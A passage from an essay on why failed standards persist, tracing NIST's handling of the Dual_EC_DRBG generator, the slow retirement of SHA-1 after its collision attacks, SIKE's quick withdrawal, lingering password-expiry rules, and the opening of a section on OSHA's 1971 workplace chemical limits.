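Committees sometimes avoid a deadlock by writing optional parts into a standard. X9 did something similar when it accepted several generators and then allowed alternative points. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote another of the reports for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, observes that committees often accept a proposal that has one strong-willed supporter if it "seems harmless". Members who disliked the NSA's generator could use another one, so they had little reason to spend months fighting it.

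This explains X9's behaviour better than NIST's. SP 800-90 was NIST's own publication, which it could change without a committee's consent. The law did require NIST to consult the NSA, and under a 1989 agreement either agency could take some disputes as far as the president, with no action until they were resolved. Felten warned that people might have read this as giving the NSA a veto. But he gives no example of the NSA using it over this generator, and NIST acted within days of the press reports. NIST seems to have deferred to the NSA by choice.

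### Six years without action

The experts explain how the generator got into the standard in much more detail than why it stayed there after 2007. One likely reason is that outsiders had no obvious way to report a problem. NIST asked for comments on drafts during fixed periods, and Kelsey concedes that it was unclear where to send a comment about a document not open for review. But this can't be the main reason, because NIST invited comments on a revision in 2011, and the revised standard it published in January 2012 still included the generator.

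The way NIST framed the problem probably mattered more. A NIST employee told the experts that the agency had asked itself whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. The first question required critics to show that somebody knew the hidden number. No outsider could do that, however good the mathematics, so NIST could repeat its 2007 answer indefinitely. Only evidence about the NSA's intentions could change that answer, and the 2013 leaks provided some without adding to the mathematics.

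Cryptographers also applied little pressure, because they thought nobody used the generator. Bernstein writes that they considered it dead and buried after 2007. They didn't know that RSA Security, a large security company, had made it the default in BSAFE, a software library that manufacturers built into many commercial devices. Most of the people using it didn't know which generator they had.

### What is documented and what is alleged

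NIST confirms that the NSA supplied the generator and its points. It also confirms that the bias and the possible back door came up while the standard was being written, and that NIST kept the generator anyway. The leaked documents also describe an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards.

Nobody has published the hidden number for these points, so the claim that the NSA knew it is an inference, though a strong one. Felten calls a trapdoor "highly likely", and the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, another of the visiting experts, thinks the standard "almost certainly" contains one. Lipner was more cautious and saw no clear signs of deliberate sabotage by NIST or the NSA in the history that NIST presented. Felten and Rivest's conclusion is more convincing because the NSA failed to explain the points, opposed a simple fix and had a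 programme for weakening standards.

Rivest notes that the design would give access only to whoever held a secret number, so in principle it helped the NSA but not foreign spies. Felten still counts the back door as a risk to all users, since another party could obtain the number. Bernstein points out that anyone who penetrated the NSA's security could have copied the number, which is 78 digits long.

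The claims about RSA are less certain, although it is well established that BSAFE used the generator by default. Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, a post on a cryptographer's blog, recounts a Reuters report from late 2013 that RSA had taken $10 million to put the back door into its software. RSA denied that it had made a secret contract to use a generator it knew to be flawed. The post describes this denial as unclear, and the denial does leave open whether RSA was paid for some other stated purpose. But the post also says that RSA may have chosen the generator innocently, because it was a NIST standard.

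### What NIST changed

NIST now plans to name all co-authors of its standards, including those from the NSA. It had listed the NSA co-authors of SP 800-90A only in the acknowledgements. In early 2015 Kelsey also announced that NIST would publish the comments it received, answer each one publicly, keep better records and hire more cryptographers. He thought these changes might help but were mostly not enough without a different culture at NIST and more independence from the NSA.

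Kelsey said NIST planned to keep an email address open at all times for each document, so that people could report defects they discovered outside a comment period. There is some evidence that NIST now also records such defects publicly. *NIST SP 800-186* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) set out NIST's recommended elliptic curves in February 2023. By April NIST had found an issue in one section, and it added a note to the document's web page linking to a list of planned corrections.

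This is an improvement on unanswered remarks at meetings. But in the note NIST only promises a correction in some future revision, and no powerful party opposed the change, so the case is a weak test of whether NIST would now act on a serious defect against another agency's wishes. Preneel had recommended an emergency procedure for revising standards, and Rivest wanted standards to expire unless NIST renewed them by a set date. An open mailbox would only have collected more objections to the generator, whereas an expiry date would have forced NIST to justify it again after 2007.

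NIST's ordinary revisions can still be slow. Several of the visiting experts also wanted NIST to replace or supplement its older elliptic curves, which the NSA had generated from unexplained starting values. NIST asked for comments on new curves in 2015 and published the resulting standards in February 2023. This change was less urgent because nobody had found a practical weakness in the old curves.

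### The three dates

Shumow and Ferguson publicly showed in August 2007 that the technical basis had failed, although the papers on bias had already shown a less serious defect in early 2006.

NIST acknowledged the problem in September 2013, when it advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. Its staff admitted in 2014 that they should never have included the generator in the standard in that form.

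NIST formally withdrew the generator in June 2015, when it published the revised standard without it.

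## SHA-1: a broken hash function held in place by its installed base

NIST could drop Dual_EC_DRBG without a transition period because few products depended on it. SHA-1, an older NIST standard, was part of almost every commercial security product when researchers broke it in 2005. A replacement already existed, and about a year later NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures. But NIST does not plan to finish removing SHA-1 until the end of 2030.

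SHA-1 is a hash function that turns any file into a 160-bit fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one letter of a contract gives a completely different hash, so software that signs a contract digitally signs only the hash, which is faster than signing the whole text. But if a fraudster prepares two contracts with the same hash, known as a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

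Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes. The important question is how much computation it takes to find one. The simplest method is to hash a huge number of files and look for a match. With N files there are about N²/2 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2^160 of matching. A match therefore becomes likely at around 2^80 files, which is more than a million billion billion.

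Cryptographers said that SHA-1 gave 80 bits of security against collisions, meaning that no method could find one in far fewer than 2^80 steps. This claim was the technical basis for using SHA-1 in signatures. A method that needs 2^69 steps takes 1/2,048 as many, which disproves the claim. The attack may still need more computation than anyone can carry out, so a technical basis can fail years before the failure is dangerous.

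### The attacks get cheaper

A draft paper by three researchers, mostly from Shandong University in China, began to circulate in February 2005. Financial Cryptography's *Shandong team attacks SHA-1* (2005) reported it on the 16th and warned that early leaks might be exaggerated. Schneier had fewer doubts and wrote in *SHA-1 Broken* that the result "pretty much puts a bullet into SHA-1" for digital signatures. The full paper, *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (Wang, Yin and Yu, 2005), was presented in August. It confirmed the claim and described a method that needed fewer than 2^69 steps.

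SHA-1 cuts a file into blocks and scrambles each block in 80 steps. Wang and her colleagues took two identical blocks, made small changes to one, and chose further changes to cancel the effect of the first a few steps later. The first pair of blocks still left a small difference, which a second pair removed. They produced a collision only for a weakened SHA-1 with 58 steps, because attacking the full version took 2^69 hash operations, which was out of reach. In August 2005, Schneier's *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* quoted "Attacks always get better; they never get worse," a saying he had heard came from the NSA.

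The first public collision came 12 years later. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented two PDF files with the same hash but different pictures. The calculation took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-card time, spread over several data centres. The researchers estimated that it cost $110,000, according to TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*.

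These two PDFs had to begin with the same data, which limits what a forger can do. In a chosen-prefix collision, the forger can pick two different beginnings, such as two people's names, and then add data that makes the hashes match. Leurent and Peyrin carried out the first such attack on SHA-1 and published it in 2020 in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. They paid $75,000 to rent 900 gaming graphics cards for two months, and estimated that the attack would have cost $45,000 at later prices.

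Researchers used a SHA-1 collision against PGP, a system in which people sign one another's encryption keys to vouch for the owner's identity. They made two keys with the same hash, one with the attacker's name and picture and the other with the victim's name. Anyone who signed the attacker's key would unknowingly have vouched for the fake key in the victim's name too.

| Year | Attack on SHA-1 | Steps | Cost |
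|---|---|---|---|
| – | Brute force | 2^80 | 12 million graphics cards for a year |
| 2005 | Collision, in theory | 2^69 | Out of reach |
| 2013 | Collision, in theory | 2^61 | Out of reach for academics |
| 2017 | First actual collision | 2^63.1 | $110,000 |
| 2020 | Cheaper collision | 2^61.2 | $11,000 |
| 2020 | Chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4 | $45,000 |

The brute-force figure comes from a summary of the 2017 attack by Stevens, Karpman and colleagues. The attack took more steps than the 2013 estimate because using graphics cards and distributing a large calculation both waste some work.

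### Eight years of advice from NIST

NIST reacted quickly. Its March 2006 policy, reproduced in NIST (2022), told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical. After 2010 they had to use SHA-2, a family of stronger hash functions that NIST had published in 2002. But NIST let this deadline slip. In 2011 it only deprecated new SHA-1 signatures, discouraging them without banning them, and it banned them at the end of 2013.

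The policy had little effect outside the government. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file signed by a company called a certificate authority. In February 2014 the internet research firm Netcraft found that more than 90% of web certificates still used SHA-1.

NIST staff blame much of the delay on backward compatibility. In *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that many protocols used SHA-1 signatures to prove a computer's identity, so NIST had to keep allowing them in some circumstances. Slow changes are normal in cryptography. The move from Triple DES, a stopgap cipher, to its successor took 23 years.

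SHA-1 also persisted, according to Stevens and colleagues, because many companies did not take the threat seriously while nobody could produce a collision. The 2005 attack was indeed too expensive to harm anyone, but it was certain to become cheaper. Because changing a hash function takes years, companies that waited for a collision started too late.

### Waiting for others to move

Economists have studied this kind of delay since the 1980s. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had learned it and manufacturers built what typists knew, so each group's choice reinforced the other's. QWERTY survived even though, in David's view, the layout August Dvorak patented in 1936 was faster.

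Brian Arthur put the idea into a mathematical model in 1989. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Some prefer the first and others the second, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. A chance run of early buyers can put one technology so far ahead that even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it. Every later buyer then chooses it as well, although the other technology might have served them better. Economists call this path dependence, because the result depends on the order of early events. SHA-1 got its early lead from a government standard rather than from chance, but its popularity reinforced itself in the same way.

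Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) whether users could stay stuck on an old standard even if all of them wanted to move to a new one. Suppose the old standard is worth 10 to each of two companies, and the new one is worth 12 to each if both move. A company that moves alone gets only 6, because it can no longer work with the other.

If both companies know these numbers, both will move. Once the first has moved, the second gets 12 by following and at most 10 by staying behind, so it follows. The first can predict this and has no reason to wait. Farrell and Saloner showed that the same reasoning works for any number of companies that choose in turn. Excess inertia therefore requires incomplete information, meaning that at least one company is unsure what the others want.

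Suppose the first company thinks there is a probability p that the second will follow. Moving is then worth 12p + 6(1 − p) on average, which is more than 10 only if p is above two-thirds. At 60% the average is 9.6, so the first company doesn't move. If the second company reasons the same way, both stay on the old standard, although both would gain from changing. Talking can solve this if they want the same thing, but is less reliable if one of them prefers the old standard.

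Website owners faced a similar risk with SHA-1. A certificate that used SHA-256, a member of the SHA-2 family, would lock out visitors whose old devices couldn't read it, and owners couldn't control when those visitors upgraded.

The owner also gained very little security by moving alone. As long as browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates and some authority still issued them, an attacker could try to forge one for any website, including one that had already moved. Leurent and Peyrin similarly point out that even if few people use SHA-1, an attacker in the middle of an encrypted connection may be able to force both sides to use it if they still allow it. Much of the benefit came only when everyone stopped accepting SHA-1, so even an owner who was sure that most other websites would move had a reason to wait.

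### How browser makers ended the wait

A few companies make nearly all web browsers, and a certificate that browsers reject is almost useless to a public website. In November 2013 Microsoft announced that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 web certificates at the start of 2017. In September 2014 Google announced that Chrome would soon show increasingly severe warnings on sites whose SHA-1 certificates expired after 2016. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules, banned authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates starting in January 2016.

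In the example above, a deadline after which the old standard is worthless reduces the value of staying to 0, so a company should move even if it expects to move alone and get only 6. The others face the same date, so it can also expect them to move and give it the full 12. In their work on standards committees, Farrell and Simcoe list following a dominant firm or customer as one of four paths to compatibility.

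Some certificate authorities tried to postpone the deadline through Ballot 152 at the CA/Browser Forum, which would have let them keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for longer. But in October 2015 Stevens and two colleagues found a collision in SHA-1's core component and estimated that a full one would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing time. Schneier had forecast in 2012 that it would cost about $700,000 in 2015. The ballot's supporters withdrew it almost immediately, so the cost of an attack did influence decisions once a deadline was in place.

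In less than three years, the web went from using SHA-1 almost everywhere to hardly using it at all, after eight years in which NIST's advice had achieved very little. Mozilla measured SHA-1 certificates on 3.5% of secure connections in May 2016 and 0.8% that October. Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting them in early 2017, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May. The browser makers were only partly responsible for the decline, because old devices were also disappearing, which made the switch easier every year.

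Their deadlines also hurt people who had no say in them. In December 2015 Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, estimated that 3 to 7% of browsers in use could not handle SHA-256, many of them on old phones in poorer countries. Browser makers also took some risk. When Mozilla began rejecting newly issued SHA-1 certificates in January 2016, some users behind security-scanning software lost access to encrypted websites, and Mozilla reversed the change within days.

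### Where no one could set a date

Browser makers had no power over devices that did not use a browser. According to Stevens and colleagues, up to 10% of credit card payment systems still relied on SHA-1 in 2017. Some certificate authorities had also withdrawn some of their old certificates from the browsers' lists so they could keep serving old devices without following the forum's rules.

Leurent and Peyrin collected measurements of other uses around the end of 2019. About 3% of the million most popular websites still used SHA-1 to sign the opening exchange of a connection, even though their certificates no longer used it. The figure was 17% for servers that accept remote logins through SSH, mostly because they ran old software. These signatures were hard to attack because a forger would usually have to find a collision within seconds. Eighteen percent of top-level domains, such as country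 domains, also still used SHA-1 in DNSSEC, the system that signs internet address records.

The OpenSSH project, which makes the most widely used SSH software, warned in 2020 that it would disable SHA-1 signatures, and did so by default the following year. The change had no effect on servers whose owners never installed the update. Browsers usually update themselves, so their makers' deadlines were much more effective.

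Git, the program most software developers use to track changes to code, has been especially slow to change. It identifies every file and every set of changes by its SHA-1 hash, so a developer who signs a change is signing a SHA-1 hash, as *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains. Git can detect files made with the known attacks, which reduces the danger. The Bitcoin Core project also adds a stronger hash to the changes it signs, but the developers of Guix, which distributes software, judged that doing this for every change would probably be too burdensome.

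Since 2020 Git has been able to create repositories that use SHA-256. At first these could not exchange changes with SHA-1 repositories, so a developer who switched alone could not share work with everyone still using SHA-1. Git's developers can change the default for new repositories, but they can't make millions of existing projects convert.

NIST does have power over the products the US government buys. Its draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) bars agencies from creating new SHA-1 signatures but lets them check old ones. They may use SHA-1 for most other kinds of protection until the end of 2030. After that, NIST will not allow the government to buy cryptographic modules that still use it. NIST gave manufacturers eight years' notice of this deadline.

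Many of the remaining uses of SHA-1 are secure even if collisions can be found. For instance, HMAC combines a message with a secret key before hashing it, so that the recipient can tell whether anyone has altered the message. An attacker who doesn't know the key gains little from finding collisions. The technical basis for using SHA-1 in HMAC has therefore not failed as it has for signatures, and keeping it there for a while is reasonable.

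But partial approval is confusing. In a January mailing-list post, *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*, Goldman (2026) asked whether SHA-1 was really still on the list of approved algorithms in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Another member replied that it was, for uses where collisions don't matter. A less careful developer might see SHA-1 on the list and use it for signatures, which is a good argument for removing it completely.

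In its *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023), NIST said it would remove SHA-1 from the standard, but it had not yet begun writing the new version. NIST will keep the SHA-1 specification available even after 2030 so that people can still read and check old data.

### Was the delay a mistake?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that lock-in does much harm. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they argued that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. The best-known study in its favour, by the US Navy in 1944, had weak controls, and Dvorak may have been involved in it. A 1956 study for the US government found no advantage in retraining typists. QWERTY may therefore have survived because it was good enough.

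They later set out a more general test. Lock-in that looks bad in hindsight is an error only if people knew of a better option at the time, could have switched to it, and would have gained more than they lost by switching.

To apply the test, we have to count everyone's costs and benefits, which are hard to measure. For example, a payment company that keeps old terminals saves money on replacements, but customers and banks may bear much of the loss from fraud.

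SHA-1 meets the first condition, since SHA-2 was available before the attack. Whether switching was worth the cost depends on the use and the year. In 2006 it would have been wasteful to replace every device that relied on SHA-1, because nobody could afford the attack. By the mid-2010s a criminal group could afford it, and most websites could get a better certificate at their next renewal, so delaying the switch for signatures had become an error. No one has publicly documented a criminal forgery with SHA-1, so the error may have done little harm, but this was partly luck.

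What happened with MD5, an older hash function, could have happened with SHA-1. Wang and others found MD5 collisions in 2004, and in 2008 researchers used a stronger attack to create a fake certificate authority. MD5 stayed in use anyway. In 2012 investigators discovered that the makers of Flame, an espionage program, had forged an MD5 signature so that the program could spread through Windows Update.

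Choosing SHA-1 for a new system was much harder to justify than keeping it in an old one. Linus Torvalds began writing Git in April 2005, two months after the attack on SHA-1 became public. Git had no users yet, so choosing SHA-256 would have meant little more than longer identifiers and slightly slower calculations. Torvalds argued that Git needed its hashes mainly to detect accidental damage, not to provide security. But people later began to sign their changes, and by then the installed base was enormous. Git's choice fails Liebowitz and Margolis's test more clearly than any other decision to use SHA-1.

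### SIKE: a broken scheme with few users

SIKE was a method for agreeing on encryption keys that its designers hoped would resist future quantum computers. On 5 July 2022 NIST chose it as one of four candidates for further study in its competition for such methods. At the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. The designers soon accepted that SIKE was insecure and that nobody should use it, and NIST dropped it. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE in an experiment in 2019, but there was no transition period because few if any important products depended on it.

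The contrast between SIKE and SHA-1 suggests that SHA-1's installed base was the main reason it took longer to retire, but the attacks were also different. Anyone with an ordinary computer could break SIKE immediately, whereas nobody could carry out the 2005 attack on SHA-1. An attack as severe as the one on SIKE would probably have sped up SHA-1's retirement.

MD5 helps separate the two explanations. Its collisions were practical from 2004, but it had a large installed base and was still hard to get rid of in 2017. A devastating attack is therefore not enough to remove a widely used standard quickly. It is much easier to let researchers attack a scheme for several years before anyone depends on it, as NIST did with SIKE, than to replace it once it is in use.

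### The three dates

Wang, Yin and Yu's result became public in February 2005 and showed that SHA-1 did not provide 80 bits of security against collisions. They published the details in August.

NIST acknowledged the failure in March 2006, when it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical.

NIST banned federal agencies from using SHA-1 in new signatures at the end of 2013, and the main browsers stopped accepting it in web certificates during 2017. NIST plans to end the remaining approved uses, except for handling old data, on 31 December 2030, but it has no power to end SHA-1's use in Git.

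## Password expiry: a rule that outlived its withdrawal

In 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop making people change their passwords at regular intervals, but many still require it. An administrator can usually turn the rule off in a settings menu, which leaves users and the help desk with less work. A college that drops a 90-day rule doesn't have to wait for anyone else or risk locking people out, as a website owner did with visitors on old phones when giving up SHA-1 early.

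### The 1985 formula

ACM Queue, a computing magazine, traces many of today's password rules to guidance that the US Defense Department published in 1985. The *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline* (Brand and Makey, 1985) gives two reasons for changing passwords regularly. A thief may have learned a password without anyone noticing, and changing it shuts the thief out. The longer a password stays in use, the more guesses an attacker can make.

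Brand and Makey turned the second reason into a formula:

P = L × R / S

L is the password's lifetime in days, R is the number of guesses an attacker can make each day, and S is the number of possible passwords. P is the chance that the attacker guesses the password before it expires.

The example came from a real network, where an attacker on a slow telephone connection could make 8.5 guesses a minute, which is 12,240 a day or about 4.5 million a year. To keep the chance of a correct guess in that year to one in a million, the system needs about 4.5 trillion possible passwords. Nine random letters are enough, with 5.4 trillion combinations.

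Cutting the lifetime to six months halves the number of possible passwords needed, but eight letters allow only 0.2 trillion, so the password still needs nine. Brand and Makey concluded that lifetime was "not the critical factor" as long as people changed their passwords at least once a year. Adding a tenth letter would make a successful guess 26 times less likely, compared with four times for changing the password four times as often.

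Even this fourfold gain is misleading, because P is the chance of guessing one particular password. An attacker who keeps guessing all year has a quarter of the chance against each of four passwords, so the chance of guessing at least one of them is almost the same as with a single password. Expiry does limit how long a guessed password stays useful.

Brand and Makey recommended the one-year maximum, which also did not come from the formula, as protection against "unknown threats" and left the exact figure to local managers.

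### Which assumptions failed

The example assumed that the attacker had to guess through the login screen. Computers normally store a hash of each password, and an attacker who copies the file of hashes can test guesses much faster on another machine. Brand and Makey warned about this attack but left it out of their calculation. At a billion guesses a second, a computer would try every nine-letter password in about an hour and a half. To keep P at one in a million, users would need a new password every five thousandths of a second.

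The formula also assumes that every possible password is equally likely. For this reason, Brand and Makey wanted computers to generate all passwords at random. Many organisations adopted the expiry date but let people choose their own passwords, so attackers could guess the popular ones first.

Other attacks don't involve guessing. NIST points out that fake login pages and software that records keystrokes capture complex passwords as easily as simple ones. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) notes that password rules date from a time when security concerns were different.

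### Guessing the new password from the old one

The other reason for expiry, shutting out someone who has stolen a password, holds only if the thief can't guess the new one. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) reports the first large test of this. The test used old accounts from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, which required users to change their passwords every three months.

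The researchers obtained 51,141 hashed passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the order each user had chosen them. They cracked about 31,000 of them. For the main test they used the 7,752 accounts with at least one cracked password that the user had later replaced.

They then wrote a program that takes an old password and makes small changes to it, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", capitalising a letter or moving a block of digits. The program could make 534 such changes and combine up to three. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the accounts to find which changes people make most often, and tested it on the rest.

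When the program could check its guesses against a stolen hash, it found 41% of the later passwords, in under three seconds each on average. With a list of only 50 changes, it found 17% in fewer than five guesses on average, so it could often succeed before a login page locked the account.

The sample probably favoured weak passwords, because it left out accounts for which the researchers had cracked no passwords. But even if the program had failed on every account they left out, its success rate would still have been about 31%. The study also had no comparison group without expiry, so it can't show whether the rule made people choose weaker passwords in the first place.

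The program failed on 59% of the accounts, and in those cases a new password might well have shut a thief out. Expiry therefore has some benefit, but much less than the 1985 reasoning implied. Zhang and his colleagues suggested abolishing it and perhaps requiring much longer passwords instead.

### NIST reverses its advice

NIST published the first edition of its guidelines on electronic identity, SP 800-63, in 2004. According to Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005), the guidelines limited an attacker's chance of guessing a password over its lifetime to one in 1,024 at the lowest security level and one in 16,384 at the next. Agencies could meet these limits by shortening the password's lifetime or by blocking accounts after a few wrong guesses. Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions*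 that editions before 2017 treated regular password changes as best practice.

In June 2017, NIST reversed this advice. It wrote that organisations "should not" require periodic changes but must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised a password (NIST, 2017). It explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and then make small, predictable changes.

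The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Apthorpe and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Habib and others, which found that people's new passwords were usually about as strong as their old ones. The Chapel Hill study supports the second claim much more directly.

NIST also advised against composition rules, which require a mix of letters, digits and symbols. These rules follow from the same formula, since a larger alphabet gives more possible passwords. But attackers know that someone who would have chosen "password" is quite likely to choose "Password1!" instead.

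In NIST's guidelines, "should not" is advice and "shall not" is a prohibition for anyone claiming to follow them. The next revision of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* took almost four years and went through two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. The final text (NIST, 2025), published on 31 July, changed "should not" to "shall not" for both mandatory periodic password changes and composition rules. Passwords now need at least 15 characters if they are the only protection, or eight if users must also prove their identity in another way. Organisations must also reject common or leaked passwords and limit the number of failed logins.

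These guidelines are voluntary for private organisations. NIST's approval had helped keep Dual_EC_DRBG in use, but its advice against password expiry had much less influence on organisations that did not have to follow it.

### Half of the colleges still had the rule

Apthorpe and colleagues read the published password policies of 135 American and Canadian colleges and universities, chosen from the top of several national rankings. They finished checking the policies in May 2025, when NIST's advice was still that organizations "should not" require periodic password changes.

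| Practice | Required for everyone | Required for some | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular password changes | 36 (27%) | 14 (10%) | 18 (13%) |
| Composition rules | 62 (46%) | 14 (10%) | 18 (13%) |

Half of the colleges required or recommended expiry. The most common interval was a year, though one college set it at 30 days. Chapel Hill, whose old passwords had provided the evidence in 2010, still required everyone to change their passwords.

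These figures describe written policies, which may differ from practice. Some colleges may no longer enforce their rules, and others may have unpublished ones. The researchers asked 100 IT departments to check the findings, but only four gave useful answers.

The problem extends beyond colleges. Apthorpe and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, which found that 45% of 120 popular websites required particular types of characters and only 13% followed all the relevant best practices. They also cite a 2023 study of German companies by Gerlitz and others, published after Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had dropped expiry from its guidance. Requests to change passwords were becoming less common, but some organisations still thought expiry improved security, and others were in industries, such as finance, that still required it.

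### Auditors, contracts and personal risk

Auditors could check passwords against a federal standard as early as 1985, when NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, published one on password use. NIST told managers to write the technical features they wanted into purchasing documents. *Auditing Password Usage*, by Branstad and Gallegos, offered the new standard to auditors as a guide and included password lifetime among the topics to cover.

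Expiry is also easy to audit. An auditor can read "90 days" on a settings page in a minute, but it takes much longer to find out whether an organisation would notice a stolen password. In December 2017, six months after NIST changed its advice, a security checklist for assessors on STIG Viewer (2017) still required passwords to change at set intervals and gave the policy itself as the reason: "to meet password policy requirements".

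Auditors had some reason to be cautious. Secure Ideas (2018), a company that tests clients' security, complained that clients defended weak password policies by claiming NIST no longer required complex passwords. These clients were quoting the part of NIST's advice that saved them work. In *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, Fulmer, Walters and Arnold (2019) wrote in an auditors' journal that the advice brought benefits but also "new risk and implementation challenges". A company that drops expiry without blocking common passwords or watching for stolen ones may become less secure.

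Contracts can make the rule compulsory. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments, long required a password change every 90 days. Version 4, published in 2022, still requires this for accounts protected only by a password, unless the business continuously assesses the risk of each account. Insurers that ask applicants about their password policies could have a similar effect, though it is unclear how many still expect passwords to expire.

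Organisations also copy rules from older documents. The U.S. Air Force, for example, listed the 1985 guideline as a related publication in its own password manual. A manager who copies "90 days" from another organisation's policy usually doesn't copy the reasoning behind it, and so can't tell that the reasoning no longer applies.

Finally, the person who removes the rule risks being blamed for a later break-in. Suppose a university has 30,000 users who each spend five minutes changing a password four times a year. Abolishing expiry would save 10,000 hours a year, but each user would save only 20 minutes. If a thief then used an old password to break in, everyone would know which manager had removed the control. A manager who had kept it could say that the university had followed normal practice.

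### Legitimacy, imitation or ignorance

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders see them as signs of a properly run organisation, whether or not the rules help with the work. Organisations then avoid looking too closely at what the rules achieve. A college can show its expiry policy to an auditor without checking whether the new passwords are hard to guess.

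Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field become similar partly because of pressure from bodies they depend on, such as a bank's regulator. They also argued that managers who are unsure what works copy respected peers, and that professional training spreads the same habits. Some security trainers defend password expiry. Abernathy, Lang and McMillan wrote that NIST's advice against it was among the points that caused them "some consternation".

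A simpler explanation is that many people don't know the advice has changed. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still thought the agency recommended expiry. Apthorpe and colleagues also suspect that the news has been slow to spread. They reason that colleges would save time and money by dropping the rule. But this reasoning overlooks the manager, who would be blamed for a break-in and get little of the benefit.

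Researchers could help separate these explanations by sending NIST's current text to a random half of the colleges that require expiry. If ignorance is the main cause, many of the colleges that receive the text should soon drop the rule. If audits are the main cause, colleges that have read the text should still keep the rule until their auditors accept the change. If colleges are imitating each other, they should drop the rule soon after the peers they compare themselves with. If they keep expiry mainly for appearances, researchers should find many written policies that nobody enforces.

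The evidence suggests that ignorance only partly explains why expiry rules persist. One college in the survey published an answer to why it was introducing regular password changes when they were "no longer considered best-practice". Chapel Hill's IT service had a post on its website (Johnson, 2019) about the 2010 study, *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*. Microsoft dropped expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019, calling it "an ancient and obsolete mitigation of very low value" (Sullivan, 2019).

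The evidence for outside pressure is weaker. Among US public colleges, 55% required expiry for at least some users, more than in any other group in the survey. Public colleges may face stricter audits, but the researchers did not measure this, and the group included only 20 colleges.

### Where expiry still makes sense

Expiry works better when a computer generates each new password at random, as Brand and Makey intended, because a thief then learns nothing about the new password from the old one. This is practical for passwords that programs use to connect to one another, because software can replace them automatically and nobody has to remember them. It is also sensible to change a shared password when someone who knows it leaves.

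A weaker argument for expiry applies to organisations that can't detect stolen passwords. NIST's rule relies on evidence of compromise, and a careful thief may leave none that a small college would find. The college that published its reasons argued similarly that regular changes limit how long attackers can use compromised accounts. But if passwords change once a year, a thief who steals one at a random time can still use it for six months on average. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, gives much better protection, and 70% of the colleges already required this for everyone.

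### The three dates

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter showed in October 2010 that attackers could often guess new passwords from old ones. A few experts had already questioned expiry in 2006, but without measurements.

NIST acknowledged the problem in June 2017, when it advised organisations to stop requiring periodic changes.

NIST withdrew its support for password expiry in the same document and prohibited it in its guidelines on 31 July 2025. The practice continues, so the last date is blank.

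## Workplace chemical limits in the United States: easy to adopt, hard to revise

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in most American workplaces, took most of its limits on chemicals in the air in 1971 from a list that a private association had published in 1968. OSHA has said for more than 30 years that many of these limits do not protect workers well enough. The law let OSHA adopt them without new evidence but requires a great deal of evidence to change them.

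### What the limits are and where they came from

A permissible exposure limit is the highest concentration of a substance that an employer may allow in the air a worker breathes. Most limits are averages over an eight-hour shift, in parts per million (ppm). OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) gives the example of a substance with a limit of 100 ppm. A worker spends two hours at 150 ppm, two at 75 and four at 50. The average is (2 × 150 + 2 × 75 + 4 × 50) ÷ 8 = 81.25 ppm, which is legal even though the first two hours were above 100 ppm. Some substances also have a ceiling for shorter periods.

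The 1970 law behind OSHA gave it two years to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards without a hearing or public comment. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) explains that about 400 limits came from rules for federal contractors, which had copied them from the 1968 list of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association despite its name. About 25 more came from the American Standards Association.

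Congress meant these limits as a starting point and expected OSHA to keep improving them. ACGIH's 1968 list dealt largely with acute effects, such as irritation and poisoning, and later research found that lower concentrations can cause chronic disease. ACGIH updates its list every year, but the updates do not change OSHA's limits. Some OSHA entries name the edition they came from, such as Z37.40-1969 for benzene. AI laws with numerical thresholds can become outdated in the same way.

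### The Benzene decision

After the first two years, OSHA had to use the ordinary procedure for new and revised limits. It must publish a proposal, take comments, hold a hearing if anyone asks for one, and support the final rule with substantial evidence.

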